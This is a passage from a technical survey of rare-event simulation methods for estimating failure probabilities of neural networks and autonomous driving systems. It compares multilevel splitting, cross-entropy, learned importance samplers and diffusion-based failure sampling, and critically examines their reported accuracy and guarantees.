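The main test used the CollisionDetection dataset from the formal verification literature. Its network has six inputs and classifies the trajectories of two cars as colliding or not. The network is small enough for formal verifiers to settle all 500 of the dataset's properties, of which 172 have counterexamples and 328 do not. Webb and colleagues ran AMLS on each property with the settings of the worked example and a uniform input distribution, and compared it with plain Monte Carlo using 10^10 samples.

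AMLS found counterexamples for all 172 violable properties, while plain Monte Carlo missed 8. Both methods estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328 properties, which cannot be violated. These zeros are not evidence of accuracy, because neither method can report a violation without sampling one.

AMLS and plain Monte Carlo gave matching probabilities for the more common violations. For eight properties, plain Monte Carlo found no violation in 10^10 draws. By the rule of three, the violation probability μ for each of these is probably below 3 × 10^-10, but there was no independent estimate to compare with the AMLS result. The experiment therefore shows that AMLS can find counterexamples to these eight properties, but not how accurately it estimated their violation probabilities.

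A typical AMLS run took about 3 seconds, against 3 minutes for plain Monte Carlo. Webb and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude even where violations are not rare. That comparison overstates the advantage of splitting, because plain Monte Carlo used 10^10 samples for every property. If a violation occurs once in a thousand draws, a million samples are enough to estimate its probability with a relative standard deviation of 3 per cent, and this network could process them in a fraction of a second.

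### Sensitivity to the settings

Webb and colleagues varied ρ over 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, N over 10^3, 10^4 and 10^5, and M over 100, 250 and 1000 to see how these settings matter. They judged the results on properties with μ above about 3 × 10^-7, where plain Monte Carlo was accurate.

N had no discernible effect. Larger values of ρ introduced a bias that was worse for rarer violations but still small compared with the differences between properties. M had little effect at ρ = 0.1 but a large effect at 0.25 and 0.5.

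The theory for independent samples does not predict this bias. For μ = 3 × 10^-8, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the idealised relative standard deviation from 8.1 to 5.0 per cent but requires 24 rounds of moves instead of 7. For a fixed number of evaluations, the two choices are nearly equally good in theory. The bias probably arises because imperfections in each round's sample carry over to the next, and a larger ρ means more rounds. Webb and colleagues chose 0.1 as a good compromise between bias and variance.

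### Larger networks

Webb and colleagues next estimated the probability that random noise changes the label a network gives an image. For both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and ten test images. The noise was uniform over a box around the image, and they shrank the box to make failures rarer. MNIST images have 784 pixel values, and CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many.

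On MNIST, AMLS gave acceptable accuracy with M = 250 steps and high accuracy with M = 1000. CIFAR-10 needed more steps for comparable accuracy, and Webb and colleagues tried up to 2,000. Where failures were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure, the two methods agreed closely. Plain Monte Carlo took about 20 minutes per estimate, using 5 × 10^9 samples, while AMLS took a few minutes. Splitting therefore still works in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a poorly chosen importance sampler fails, but its random walks need more steps.

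They then tried a DenseNet, an image classifier with about two million parameters, on the CIFAR-100 dataset. Memory limited them to N = 300 samples, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Plain Monte Carlo took about an hour for 5 million samples, and the two methods again agreed. With N = 300, even an idealised estimate of μ = 10^-6 has a relative standard deviation of about 42 per cent. That is precise enough to estimate a probability's order of magnitude, but not to show that one network is 20 per cent safer than another. Five million plain Monte Carlo samples are also too few to confirm probabilities much below 10^-6.

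### Comparison with Wong and Kolter's certificates

Wong and Kolter developed a way of training networks to resist small disturbances. It calculates an outer bound on the network's possible outputs for disturbances up to size ε, and trains the network on the worst case within that bound. If the worst case keeps the right label, the network is proven robust to these disturbances for that image. If not, the network may still be robust there, because the bound is loose.

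Webb and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with this robust training method, gradually raising ε to 0.1. At intervals they estimated μ for 50 test images, with P_min set to e^-250, or about 10^-109. The network was already mostly robust to noise of size 0.1 before the robust training began. The training improved its robustness at size 0.2, but at size 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 passes. The certificates could not have revealed this decline, because computing them for 0.2 or 0.3 took more memory than the graphics processor had. They were unavailable even for 0.1 before pass 32.

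Certificates give a lower bound on the share of robust images, because every certified image is robust. The share of images for which AMLS finds no failure is an upper bound, since an image with a failure can't be robust. Both bounds hold regardless of how well the random walks perform.

Webb and colleagues go further and interpret the second share as the proportion of images for which violations are rarer than P_min. This assumes that the sampler found any violations that exist, which nobody can check at 10^-109. A failing region with such a small probability can still be wide. In 784 dimensions, a box 73 per cent as wide as the original in every pixel fills only about 10^-109 of its volume. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable where an adversary chooses the inputs, since an adversary needs only one counterexample, however rare.

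### What the theory guarantees

Webb and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014). The theorem states that the estimate is unbiased for any number of samples and any number of replacements per level if two conditions hold. New inputs at each level must be independent draws from p restricted to scores above that level, and the score must have a continuous distribution below the failure level.

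The reason is easiest to see when each step replaces only the lowest-scoring input. A step then multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N, and the estimate after J steps is (1 − 1/N)^J. Guyader and colleagues proved in 2011, in a result that Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, build on, that the levels correspond to the arrival times of a Poisson process. The number of steps J needed to reach failure therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/μ), and

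E[(1 − 1/N)^J] = exp(−N·ln(1/μ) × 1/N) = μ.

The same calculation gives a relative variance of μ^(−1/N) − 1, which for large N is about ln(1/μ)/N.

Bréhier and colleagues deduce that, for large N, a relative standard deviation of ε requires about [ln²(1/μ) + ln(1/μ)]/ε² draws, not counting the work of sorting. For μ = 3 × 10^-8 and ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 draws, where plain Monte Carlo needs 3.3 billion. The number of draws grows with the square of ln(1/μ), which meets the requirement for an efficiency certificate. But the draws must be exact and independent samples from the restricted distribution, and nobody knows how to produce them for a black-box system.

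Metropolis–Hastings only approximates exact draws. After a finite number of steps, the inputs still resemble the survivors they started from, and each other. Bréhier and colleagues call the assumption of exact draws a severe practical limitation, and explain that the bias and correlations from approximate draws vanish only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

They add that the assumption is essential for the formulas for variance and computational effort but not for unbiasedness, which they expected to prove in a much more general setting. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) studies that setting. It does not by itself show that a particular implementation is unbiased, and Webb and colleagues saw a bias in their own results at the larger values of ρ.

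Continuity can also fail in practice. Suppose a simulator caps its score, so that every gap under one metre without a collision counts as −1. Once the level reaches −1, nearly all the survivors may tie at that score. The level then stops rising and each new factor is close to 1, so the algorithm may run for a very long time without the level reaching 0 or the estimate falling to P_min.

Cérou and Guyader study the algorithm with random walks of finite length. They prove that as the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to μ and its error becomes normally distributed. In this limit, choosing the levels adaptively gives the same variance as knowing the best levels in advance. The idealised variance is a lower bound, because imperfect moves add terms to it. The theorem holds under regularity conditions on the score and the moves, and because it is asymptotic, it does not bound the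 error at N = 10^4.

### Failures without near misses

A real sample can be farther from that limit when the scores don't lead to all the failures. Suppose that the automated car in the example can crash in two ways. With probability 10^-8, the leading car brakes so hard that the gap closes, and slightly gentler braking produces a near miss. With probability 10^-6, an unusual pattern of accelerations disrupts the tracking software and the car does not brake at all, while any slightly different pattern leads to an uneventful drive. The true failure probability is 1.01 × 10^-6.

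With N = 10^4, there is a 99 per cent chance that the initial draws contain no sudden failure. In that case, the algorithm discards the uneventful drives and moves towards the hard-braking crashes. A random walk with small steps cannot reach the sudden failures, because it would have to pass through drives that score below the current level. The estimate is therefore about 10^-8, a hundred times too low.

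In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the initial draws usually contain one sudden failure. It survives every level, and its copies multiply until they make up a tenth of the sample. The estimate is then about 10^-4, a hundred times too high. The estimates are correct when averaged over many repetitions. But if the tester repeats the experiment 30 times, as Webb and colleagues did to obtain their error bars, there is a 74 per cent chance that all 30 estimates will be close to 10^-8. Cérou and Guyader's convergence theorem can hold in this example too, but only when N is well above a million, and the initial draws would then find the sudden failures without any splitting.

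This problem corresponds to missing a dominating point in importance sampling. Arief and colleagues also warn of undetected underestimation in versatile methods such as subset simulation, which lack a full theoretical guarantee. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, describe underestimation as a well-known tendency in rare-event simulation and attribute it to the long upper tail of the estimates.

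Multilevel splitting agreed with plain Monte Carlo on the more common properties in the collision-detection experiment, which shows that this problem did not occur for them. The agreement does not rule the problem out for rarer failures or other systems.

### What a result of zero means

When a system cannot fail, ordinary AMLS never ends, because the levels approach the highest possible score without reaching 0. With the threshold P_min, the algorithm stops once the running estimate falls below P_min. Every further factor is at most 1, so the final estimate would also have been below P_min.

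That argument bounds the estimate, not μ itself. If the car in the example could crash only in the sudden way, μ would be 10^-6. In 99 per cent of runs, AMLS would miss these crashes at the start, lower its running estimate by a factor of ten per level, and return zero when the estimate reached P_min, whatever value the tester had chosen. With P_min = 10^-9, the true probability would be a thousand times that threshold.

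Even with perfect sampling, the algorithm can return zero when μ is above P_min, because the running estimate fluctuates. If μ is only slightly above the threshold, the algorithm will often stop too early, though this error can at least be calculated.

If none of the 10,000 initial draws fails, the rule of three gives μ ≤ 3 × 10^-4 at 95 per cent confidence, without any assumption about the random walks. The tens of millions of later evaluations can tighten that limit only if the tester assumes that the walks explored the inputs thoroughly.

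### Testing against a threshold

A tester may need to know only whether μ is below some critical value p_c. According to Tit and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues treated this question as a statistical test in 2021, running plain Monte Carlo until the evidence was sufficient. The method's error bounds require no assumption about random walks, but the number of runs is proportional to 1/p_c.

For moderately small thresholds, the extra runs that the plain test needs may be acceptable. For p_c = 10^-8, the rule of three requires 3 × 10^8 runs without a failure. With the settings of Webb and colleagues, AMLS needs about 8 × 10^7 evaluations to fall below a P_min of 10^-8, so the plain test gives a real confidence limit for less than four times as many runs. At 10^-12, however, the plain test needs 3 × 10^12 runs and AMLS about 1.2 × 10^8.

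Tit and colleagues designed a splitting test with an explicit error rate α. It replaces one input at a time, a version of the algorithm they call Last Particle simulation. Each iteration discards the lowest-scoring input, copies one of the others at random, and moves the copy by t random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the discarded input's score. If an input fails, the test does not certify the network. If m iterations pass without a failure, the test certifies that μ < p_c.

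The Poisson result shows how to choose m. If L_m is the level after m steps and the draws are exact, −ln P(s > L_m) has a gamma distribution with shape m and rate N. The test sets m so that this quantity falls below ln(1/p_c) with probability α. A network with μ at or above p_c then passes with probability at most α.

For p_c = 10^-10 and α = 1 per cent, Tit and colleagues calculate that m is 64 with N = 2, and 512 with N = 20. They typically use N = 2 and t = 50, so the test needs about 3,200 runs, which take less than an hour at one second each. Plain Monte Carlo would need 4.6 × 10^10 runs without a failure for the same threshold and confidence. Tit and colleagues say their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer runs per step than that of Webb and colleagues. Because AMLS with ρ = 0.1 takes fewer steps, the reduction in total runs is closer to a factor of 3,000, assuming the N of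 1,000 that they attribute to Webb and colleagues.

Part of this saving arises because the test only has to decide whether μ is below p_c, which is easier than estimating μ. With two samples, the estimate is almost worthless, since at μ = 10^-8 its standard deviation is a hundred times its mean. The test also rejects many safe networks. By the gamma formula, a network needs a μ as low as about 1.5 × 10^-14 to have an even chance of passing at p_c = 10^-10. With N = 20, a μ of about 8 × 10^-12 is enough, but the test then takes 25,600 runs.

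The error rate also holds only if each moved copy is effectively an independent draw. Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of the levels approaches the gamma distribution exponentially fast as the number of random steps t grows, provided that the steps can reach every region with a probability bounded away from zero. They do not show that 50 steps are enough for a particular network. A car with only sudden failures would almost certainly pass this test at p_c = 10^-10, although its failure probability is ten thousand times higher.

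### Gradients and later variants

Webb and colleagues suggested that guiding the random walks with gradients could reduce the number of steps. In their 2023 paper, Tit and colleagues built a sampler that does this. Because a gradient cannot guide a walk across the abrupt cut-offs of AMLS's levels, they replaced the levels with a gradual preference for high scores, weighting each input by exp(−βV(x)), where V(x) is the shortfall of its score below 0. At β = 0 the weighted distribution is the original input distribution, and as β grows it approaches the distribution of failures alone. As in AMLS and neural bridge sampling, the failure probability is a product of ratios between successive stages.

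They tested it on a linear score function with a known failure probability μ, running each method 200 times and counting a gradient as two evaluations. The comparison included Webb and colleagues' code with ρ = 0.1, but with only 20 steps per level. At μ = 10^-6, the gradient methods were more accurate on small budgets, and the difference disappeared on larger ones. At μ = 10^-12, they were clearly better at every budget. Gradients take little compute for a neural network on its own, but they aren't available in most black-box tests of a car in a simulator.

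*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes itself as extending the measure of Webb and colleagues from one input to a whole network. However, the failure probability averaged over all inputs may not be small. Tit and colleagues point out that a few fragile inputs usually dominate this average, in which case plain Monte Carlo can estimate it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ask instead what share of inputs have a failure probability above a tolerable limit. This requires a separate estimate for every sampled input, and they found that running AMLS on all of them took too much computation. Their faster method assumes that the scores around an input are roughly normal when the disturbances are small. They then estimate the probability of a score above 0 from the mean and standard deviation of a modest sample.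 Because the assumption is least reliable in the extreme tail, they use AMLS to calibrate these estimates. In their experiments, the combination gave the best balance between accuracy and computation.

A recent alternative for black-box models uses random walks to build an importance sampler. Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, first run a separate search for failures, which can supply starting points for the walks in several distinct regions. The walks therefore do not have to reach failures from ordinary inputs. This could help with failures that have no near misses, but only if the initial search finds them.

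## Sampling distributions that are searched for or learned

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs than splitting when its proposal distribution covers the failures, but someone testing a black-box system doesn't know where the failures are. Several algorithms therefore find the proposal from the results of earlier runs. The oldest adjusts a few parameters, and the newer ones train neural networks.

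### The cross-entropy method

Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method in the 1990s. The tester picks a family of distributions q_θ, such as Gaussians with mean θ, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal q*, which is the input distribution p restricted to failures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures closeness:

D(q* ‖ q_θ) = E_{q*}[log(q*(X)/q_θ(X))].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when q_θ gives little density to inputs that are common under q*. Since q* doesn't depend on θ, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising E_{q*}[log q_θ(X)]. If the tester already had a sample of failures from q*, this would be ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting.

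At the start there are usually no failures to fit, so the method works towards them through intermediate thresholds:

1. Take the input distribution p as the first proposal.
2. Draw N inputs from the current proposal q_k and run the system on each.
3. Set the level to the score that only the top fraction ρ reach, or to the failure level if at least that fraction fail.
4. Discard the inputs below the level, and give each remaining one the weight p(x)/q_k(x).
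5. Choose the new θ that maximises the weighted sum of log q_θ(x) over these inputs. For Gaussians with a fixed covariance, it is their weighted average.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the failure level. After the last refit, draw a new sample from the final proposal and compute the usual importance-sampling estimate.

The weights in step 4 make each fit target the high-scoring part of p rather than the samples the current proposal produces most often.

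Suppose a system has one input, X ~ N(0,1), and fails when X ≥ 4. With the family N(θ,1), ρ = 0.1 and a very large N, the first level is 1.28 and the new mean is 1.76. The second level is 3.04 and the mean moves to 3.32. More than a tenth of the next draws fail, so the level becomes 4 and the final mean is 4.23. After these three rounds, the proposal has a relative error of about 4.5, as good as the hand-picked N(4,1).

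### When the family is too poor

Now suppose the system fails when X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4. The top tenth of the draws from p lie beyond 1.64 on either side, and their average is zero. The refitted proposal is therefore p again, apart from sampling noise, and the level stays near 1.64 in later rounds. No Gaussian with variance 1 can cover both failure regions, and the one with the smallest KL divergence is no better than plain Monte Carlo.

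The method works on this example if it can change the variance. It settles on a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 4.2, whose relative error is about 17, compared with 15,800 for plain Monte Carlo. With hundreds of inputs, however, widening the proposal in many directions makes the weights collapse. A mixture of two Gaussians would also work, but the tester would have to know to use two.

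Arief and colleagues say that the cross-entropy method is efficient only if the family of proposal distributions is expressive enough and the parameters converge, so that the final proposal accounts for every dominating point.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows a milder form of the problem. It compared failures from a cross-entropy proposal with failures found by plain Monte Carlo in several traffic scenarios with noisy sensors. In one scenario, the cross-entropy proposal drew too few failures from two outlying groups and far too many from a rare group between them.

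### Testing a complete driving system

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a whole driving system, from camera images to steering. The automated car shares about 2 km of simulated Californian motorway with five other vehicles, which are driven by neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic. The simulation has about 500 random inputs. These include the positions, speeds and orientations of the vehicles, and 404 of the network weights, so the behaviour of the other drivers is also random.

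The score depends on the smallest time to collision during the run. An event counts as dangerous if this time falls below a set fraction of a second.

To keep the likelihood ratios numerically stable, O'Kelly and colleagues severely restricted the family, letting the mean of each driver weight move by at most 0.01 and keeping the covariance fixed. These limits also kept the simulated drivers reasonably realistic, but they prevented the method from getting close to q*.

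The first tests used a driving policy that relies on lidar instead of cameras, because it runs about 15 times faster. The table gives the estimated probability of a dangerous event, with standard errors, in units of 10^-5.

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
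| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

With equal numbers of final runs, the learned proposal gives a variance 2.5 times lower than plain Monte Carlo at the lowest threshold and 4.4 times lower at the next, but makes little difference at the other two. Learning the proposal took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 runs in addition to the final 100,000. If plain Monte Carlo had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error at the lowest threshold would have been about 0.5, smaller than the cross-entropy estimate's 0.89.

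The method was more efficient for the camera-based policy, where 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough. At that policy's lowest threshold, 0.22 seconds, 50,000 runs gave a standard error of 1.8 × 10^-5, compared with 4.6 × 10^-5 for plain Monte Carlo. O'Kelly and colleagues put the gain over plain simulation at a factor of 2 to 20. Their larger figure, 10 to 300 times per processor, is a comparison with driving on real roads and includes the speed of the simulator.

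The cross-entropy estimates also tend to be low. At the 0.19-second threshold, the first policy's estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from the long plain Monte Carlo run. For the camera-based policy, all four published estimates are lower than those from plain Monte Carlo, in one case by more than half. Estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs, so they are not independent, but they would tend to be low if the proposal undersampled some dangerous situations.

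The learned proposal was still useful to engineers. It boxed in the automated car with other vehicles and raised the speed of those behind it by about 20 per cent. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the simulator measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so side impacts got lower values than front or rear ones.

### Learning from weaker versions of the system

The cross-entropy method needs a score to rank the runs that pass. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, considered systems that return only pass or fail. One of their simulated agents failed about once in 110,000 episodes after training on 300,000, so another 300,000 episodes would produce only about three failures, too few to fit a model.

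An agent fails much more often during training, and the developer has usually recorded those episodes already. Uesato and colleagues therefore train a neural network f(x, v) on episodes from earlier versions of the agent to predict the probability that version v fails from starting conditions x. They then apply the network to the finished agent.

They allow for randomness that the tester can't control, so the same start may end in failure on one run and not on the next. If f*(x) is the true probability of failure from x, the mean square of one run's output is E_p[L(X)·f*(X)], where L is the likelihood ratio. The proposal that minimises it has density proportional to

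p(x) × √f*(x).

The square root is a compromise, because sampling in proportion to p·f* would select low-risk starts so rarely that their occasional failures would get very large weights.

To sample from this proposal, the algorithm draws starts from p, accepting each with probability √f(x), until it accepts one. It then runs the agent from that start. Each failure counts as 1/√f(x), and the algorithm multiplies the final average by the mean of √f over many draws from p. Rejected draws take almost no compute because they need only the predictor.

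Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change the proposal, so the predictor only has to estimate how dangerous starts are relative to each other, not how much safer the finished agent is. The crucial assumption is that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors.

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two simulators. In one, the agents drove a car around random tracks and failed if they hit a wall. In the other, they controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

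| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | With the predictor | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure (median) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Driving: estimate μ within a factor of 3 | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure (median) | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate μ within a factor of 3 | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34 times |

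The gains are much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the probability of failure, because an estimate must account for every kind of failure, not just one. The estimates had to be within a factor of 3 of the true probability 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose target but enough to choose between very different agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, plain Monte Carlo could not rank 36 because they never failed during evaluation. Choosing with the predictor gave an agent more than three times as reliable as choosing with plain Monte Carlo.

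If the predictor is wrong, the estimate remains unbiased as long as f is above zero wherever the agent can fail, but its variance increases. Suppose two groups of failures are equally likely under p, but the predictor gives 10^-2 for one and 10^-8 for the other. The algorithm accepts starts from the second group 1,000 times less often, and each failure there has 1,000 times the weight. A limited sample will probably include no failures from the second group, and the estimate will then be about half the true probability.

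Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but note that predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate risk and that their humanoid predictor was designed to give higher values for starts unlike any in its data. They also suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside, and using its result if it finds several failures. This limits the extra computation to a factor of two. But like a defensive mixture, this safeguard cannot reveal a group of failures too rare for plain Monte Carlo to find.

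They also argue that the results show good coverage, since undersampling some failures would have made the variance very large. The argument is sound here because they had reference values from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. Without such a reference, the sample variance could be small even if a group of failures were missing from the sample.

### Neural bridge sampling

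Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combined the staged approach of multilevel splitting with gradients and a learned change of coordinates. Instead of a hard cut-off at each level, they use the weighting exp(−β_k V(x)) that Tit and colleagues later adopted, where V(x) is the shortfall of the score below the failure level and β_k rises from stage to stage. If Z_k is the average of this weight under p, then

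μ = (Z_1/Z_0) × (Z_2/Z_1) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (the probability of failure in stage K).

The algorithm starts with N draws from p and repeats the following steps until a chosen share of the sample fails:

1. Choose the next β so that the ratio of successive Z's, as estimated from the current sample, stays above a fixed fraction.
2. Resample the inputs, favouring those with higher scores.
3. Move each input by T steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random walk that uses gradients to make long moves towards plausible, high-scoring inputs.
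4. Train a normalizing flow on the moved inputs.
5. Estimate the ratio Z_{k+1}/Z_k and multiply it into the running estimate.

Step 5 uses "bridge sampling", which draws on the samples from both stages. With Δ for the increase in β, and without the flow, the estimate is

(mean of exp(−ΔV/2) over the old sample) / (mean of exp(+ΔV/2) over the new sample).

The estimate is accurate when the two stages overlap. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network, learns to map the inputs to something close to a standard Gaussian. Applying such a map to each stage increases the overlap without changing the Z's, once the formula accounts for how the map stretches the space. This requires only two extra runs per input and stage, and it also gives the random walk a simpler shape to explore.

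Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain Monte Carlo and splitting on six problems, with 50,000 to 100,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the mean squared relative deviation from the reference value over ten trials, so 0.01 means a typical error of 10 per cent. For the two racing agents, the table gives only the variance because the reference values were uncertain.

| Problem | μ | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
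|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Racing agent A | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Racing agent B | 9.5 × 10^-6 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

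In the most instructive case, a hill-climbing car, other researchers had formally verified the controller, but only for starts at zero velocity. With a tiny random starting velocity, it failed about once in 60,000 attempts. The failures form a thin, curved region that random walks explore poorly, and splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on this problem. Gradients alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the flow.

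The comparison somewhat favours the gradient methods, because it counts a run that returns a score and a gradient as one run. This doesn't explain the racing results, because the racing simulator gives no gradients. Sinha and colleagues took them instead from a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the scores of earlier runs. The two racing agents had almost the same average reward, but one was more than twice as likely to fail badly.

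The method's mean squared relative error is provably at most 2KD/N if the overlap between neighbouring stages stays above a fixed minimum, where K is the number of stages and D depends on that minimum. K grows with log(1/μ), so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log(1/μ). The bound holds only in the limit of large N and large T, when the random walks have mixed well. Sinha and colleagues point out that a tester can estimate the error from a single execution of the algorithm. That estimate uses the same samples, so it can't account for a failure region that none of them reached.

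### Deep Importance Sampling

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) derives its proposal from a learned failure set. Its method, Deep Importance Sampling, trains a neural network on pass/fail results and uses the inputs the network classifies as failures to approximate the failure set. An optimiser finds the dominating points of that approximation, and the proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on them. The final stage runs the real system on new draws from the mixture and weights the failures it observes. A poor classifier therefore leads to a poor proposal, but its classifications don't enter the estimate directly.

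The first test was a nine-second motorway scene in which one car cuts in ahead of the automated car while another follows close behind. The scene has 120 random inputs, and the crash probability was about 2 × 10^-5. Arief, Cen and colleagues report that an estimate with 20 per cent uncertainty required 431,000 runs with plain Monte Carlo and 179,000 with their method, a reduction by a factor of 2.4. They concede that this reduction is unappealing once the computation for training and for the search for dominating points is added.

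In the second test, random noise on photographs of traffic signs made a classifier give the wrong label about twice in a million. The reported saving at 10 per cent uncertainty is a factor of 43. It rises to 659 with weaker noise, but the plain Monte Carlo figure in that comparison was calculated, not measured. The other plain Monte Carlo figures are also doubtful, so the savings are best read as orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is one standard error, plain Monte Carlo needs about 1.2 million runs to estimate a probability of 2 × 10^-5 with 20 per cent uncertainty, and 50 million to estimate 2 × 10^-6 with 10 per cent, for which the reported figure is 18 million.

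The traffic-sign test also departs from the theory. The approximate failure set had far more than 100 dominating points, but finding the first 100 took 72 hours, so the mixture includes only those. The search finds the most likely points first, so each omitted point is less likely than those in the mixture, but there may be enough of them to affect the estimate. A plain Monte Carlo check found one misclassification in 100,000 images, too few to show whether the estimate of 2 × 10^-6 is right.

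Deep-PrAE, which the same group had published earlier, does not rely on an accurate classifier because it estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. In the motorway test, its two versions needed only 32,000 and 40,000 runs, but their estimates were 5.3 and 2.5 times the crash probability, respectively.

### Proposals that respond to the state

A single Gaussian over a whole drive fixes in advance how the disturbances vary from step to step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, instead train a neural network that looks at the current state and returns a Gaussian for the next disturbance. In the car-following example, such a network could learn to make the leading car brake harder when the gap is already small. The weight of a complete run is the product of the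 likelihood ratios at each step:

w = [d(x_1|s_1)/q(x_1|s_1)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T)],

where d is the real distribution of the disturbance x_t in state s_t, and q is the learned one. The dynamics of the car and the simulator cancel out, so the tester doesn't need to know them. The tester does need to observe the state at every step, which is more than a final score.

Training also minimises the KL divergence from the distribution of failures, but the examples come from a Metropolis–Hastings procedure. The algorithm keeps a set of N runs. In each round it draws N new runs from the current proposal, and each may replace an old one. The probability of replacement depends on how likely the new run is under the real distribution, how near it came to failure, and how often the proposal produces such runs. The network then trains on the updated set. A smooth curve replaces the pass/fail cut-off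 because nearly all the early runs would otherwise have zero weight. The final estimate uses every run from all rounds.

In a test with an inverted pendulum, the method learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. A single Gaussian per state can therefore produce falls to both the left and the right, which would be difficult with a single Gaussian for the whole run. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer report more accurate estimates than plain Monte Carlo and earlier importance samplers on four systems. The usual condition for unbiasedness applies, and small errors at each step still multiply over a long run.

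### Surrogates for expensive simulators

Methods that need 50,000 runs are useless if one run takes a day. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, aim for hundreds. They fit a Gaussian process to the scores seen so far, which gives a predicted score m(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for any untried input. If t is the failure level, the model's probability that x fails is

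π(x) = 1 − Φ((t − m(x))/σ(x)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The product p(x)·π(x) then serves as a stand-in for the ideal proposal. The algorithm smooths it with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each sampled point, and mixes in some draws from p for exploration. Each new run improves both the Gaussian process and the proposal, and also counts towards the final estimate. Earlier methods spent one set of runs on the surrogate and another on the estimate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) is an earlier example of a search guided by a surrogate that ends in an importance-sampling estimate.

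Renganathan and Booth prove that their proposal converges to the ideal one, and say that it therefore won't miss any failure region. The proof applies as the number of runs goes to infinity. If a tester has 500 runs and draws a tenth of them from p, those 50 draws have a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting a region of probability 10^-4. The surrogate may do better if the score rises smoothly towards the region, because π(x) is larger where σ(x) is large, but it can't predict an isolated failure.

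The smoothing also limits the method to fairly few inputs. Renganathan and Booth's rule for the width of the bumps makes them about 0.3 times as wide as the distribution when there are 1,000 points in two dimensions. With as many points in 100 dimensions, they are 0.9 times as wide, so the estimate blurs most of the detail.

### Diffusion models that generate failures

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses one to generate whole sequences of disturbances. The model takes a requested score as an extra input, so the tester can ask for sequences that come within a certain distance of failure.

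Their algorithm, DiFS, first trains the model on draws from p. In each iteration, the model generates sequences for target scores spread evenly between the current level and the failure level. The algorithm runs the system on these sequences and raises the level to the score that the best 30 or 50 per cent reach. It then adds the new runs to the old ones and retrains the model on those that reached the previous level. It stops when the level reaches the failure level.

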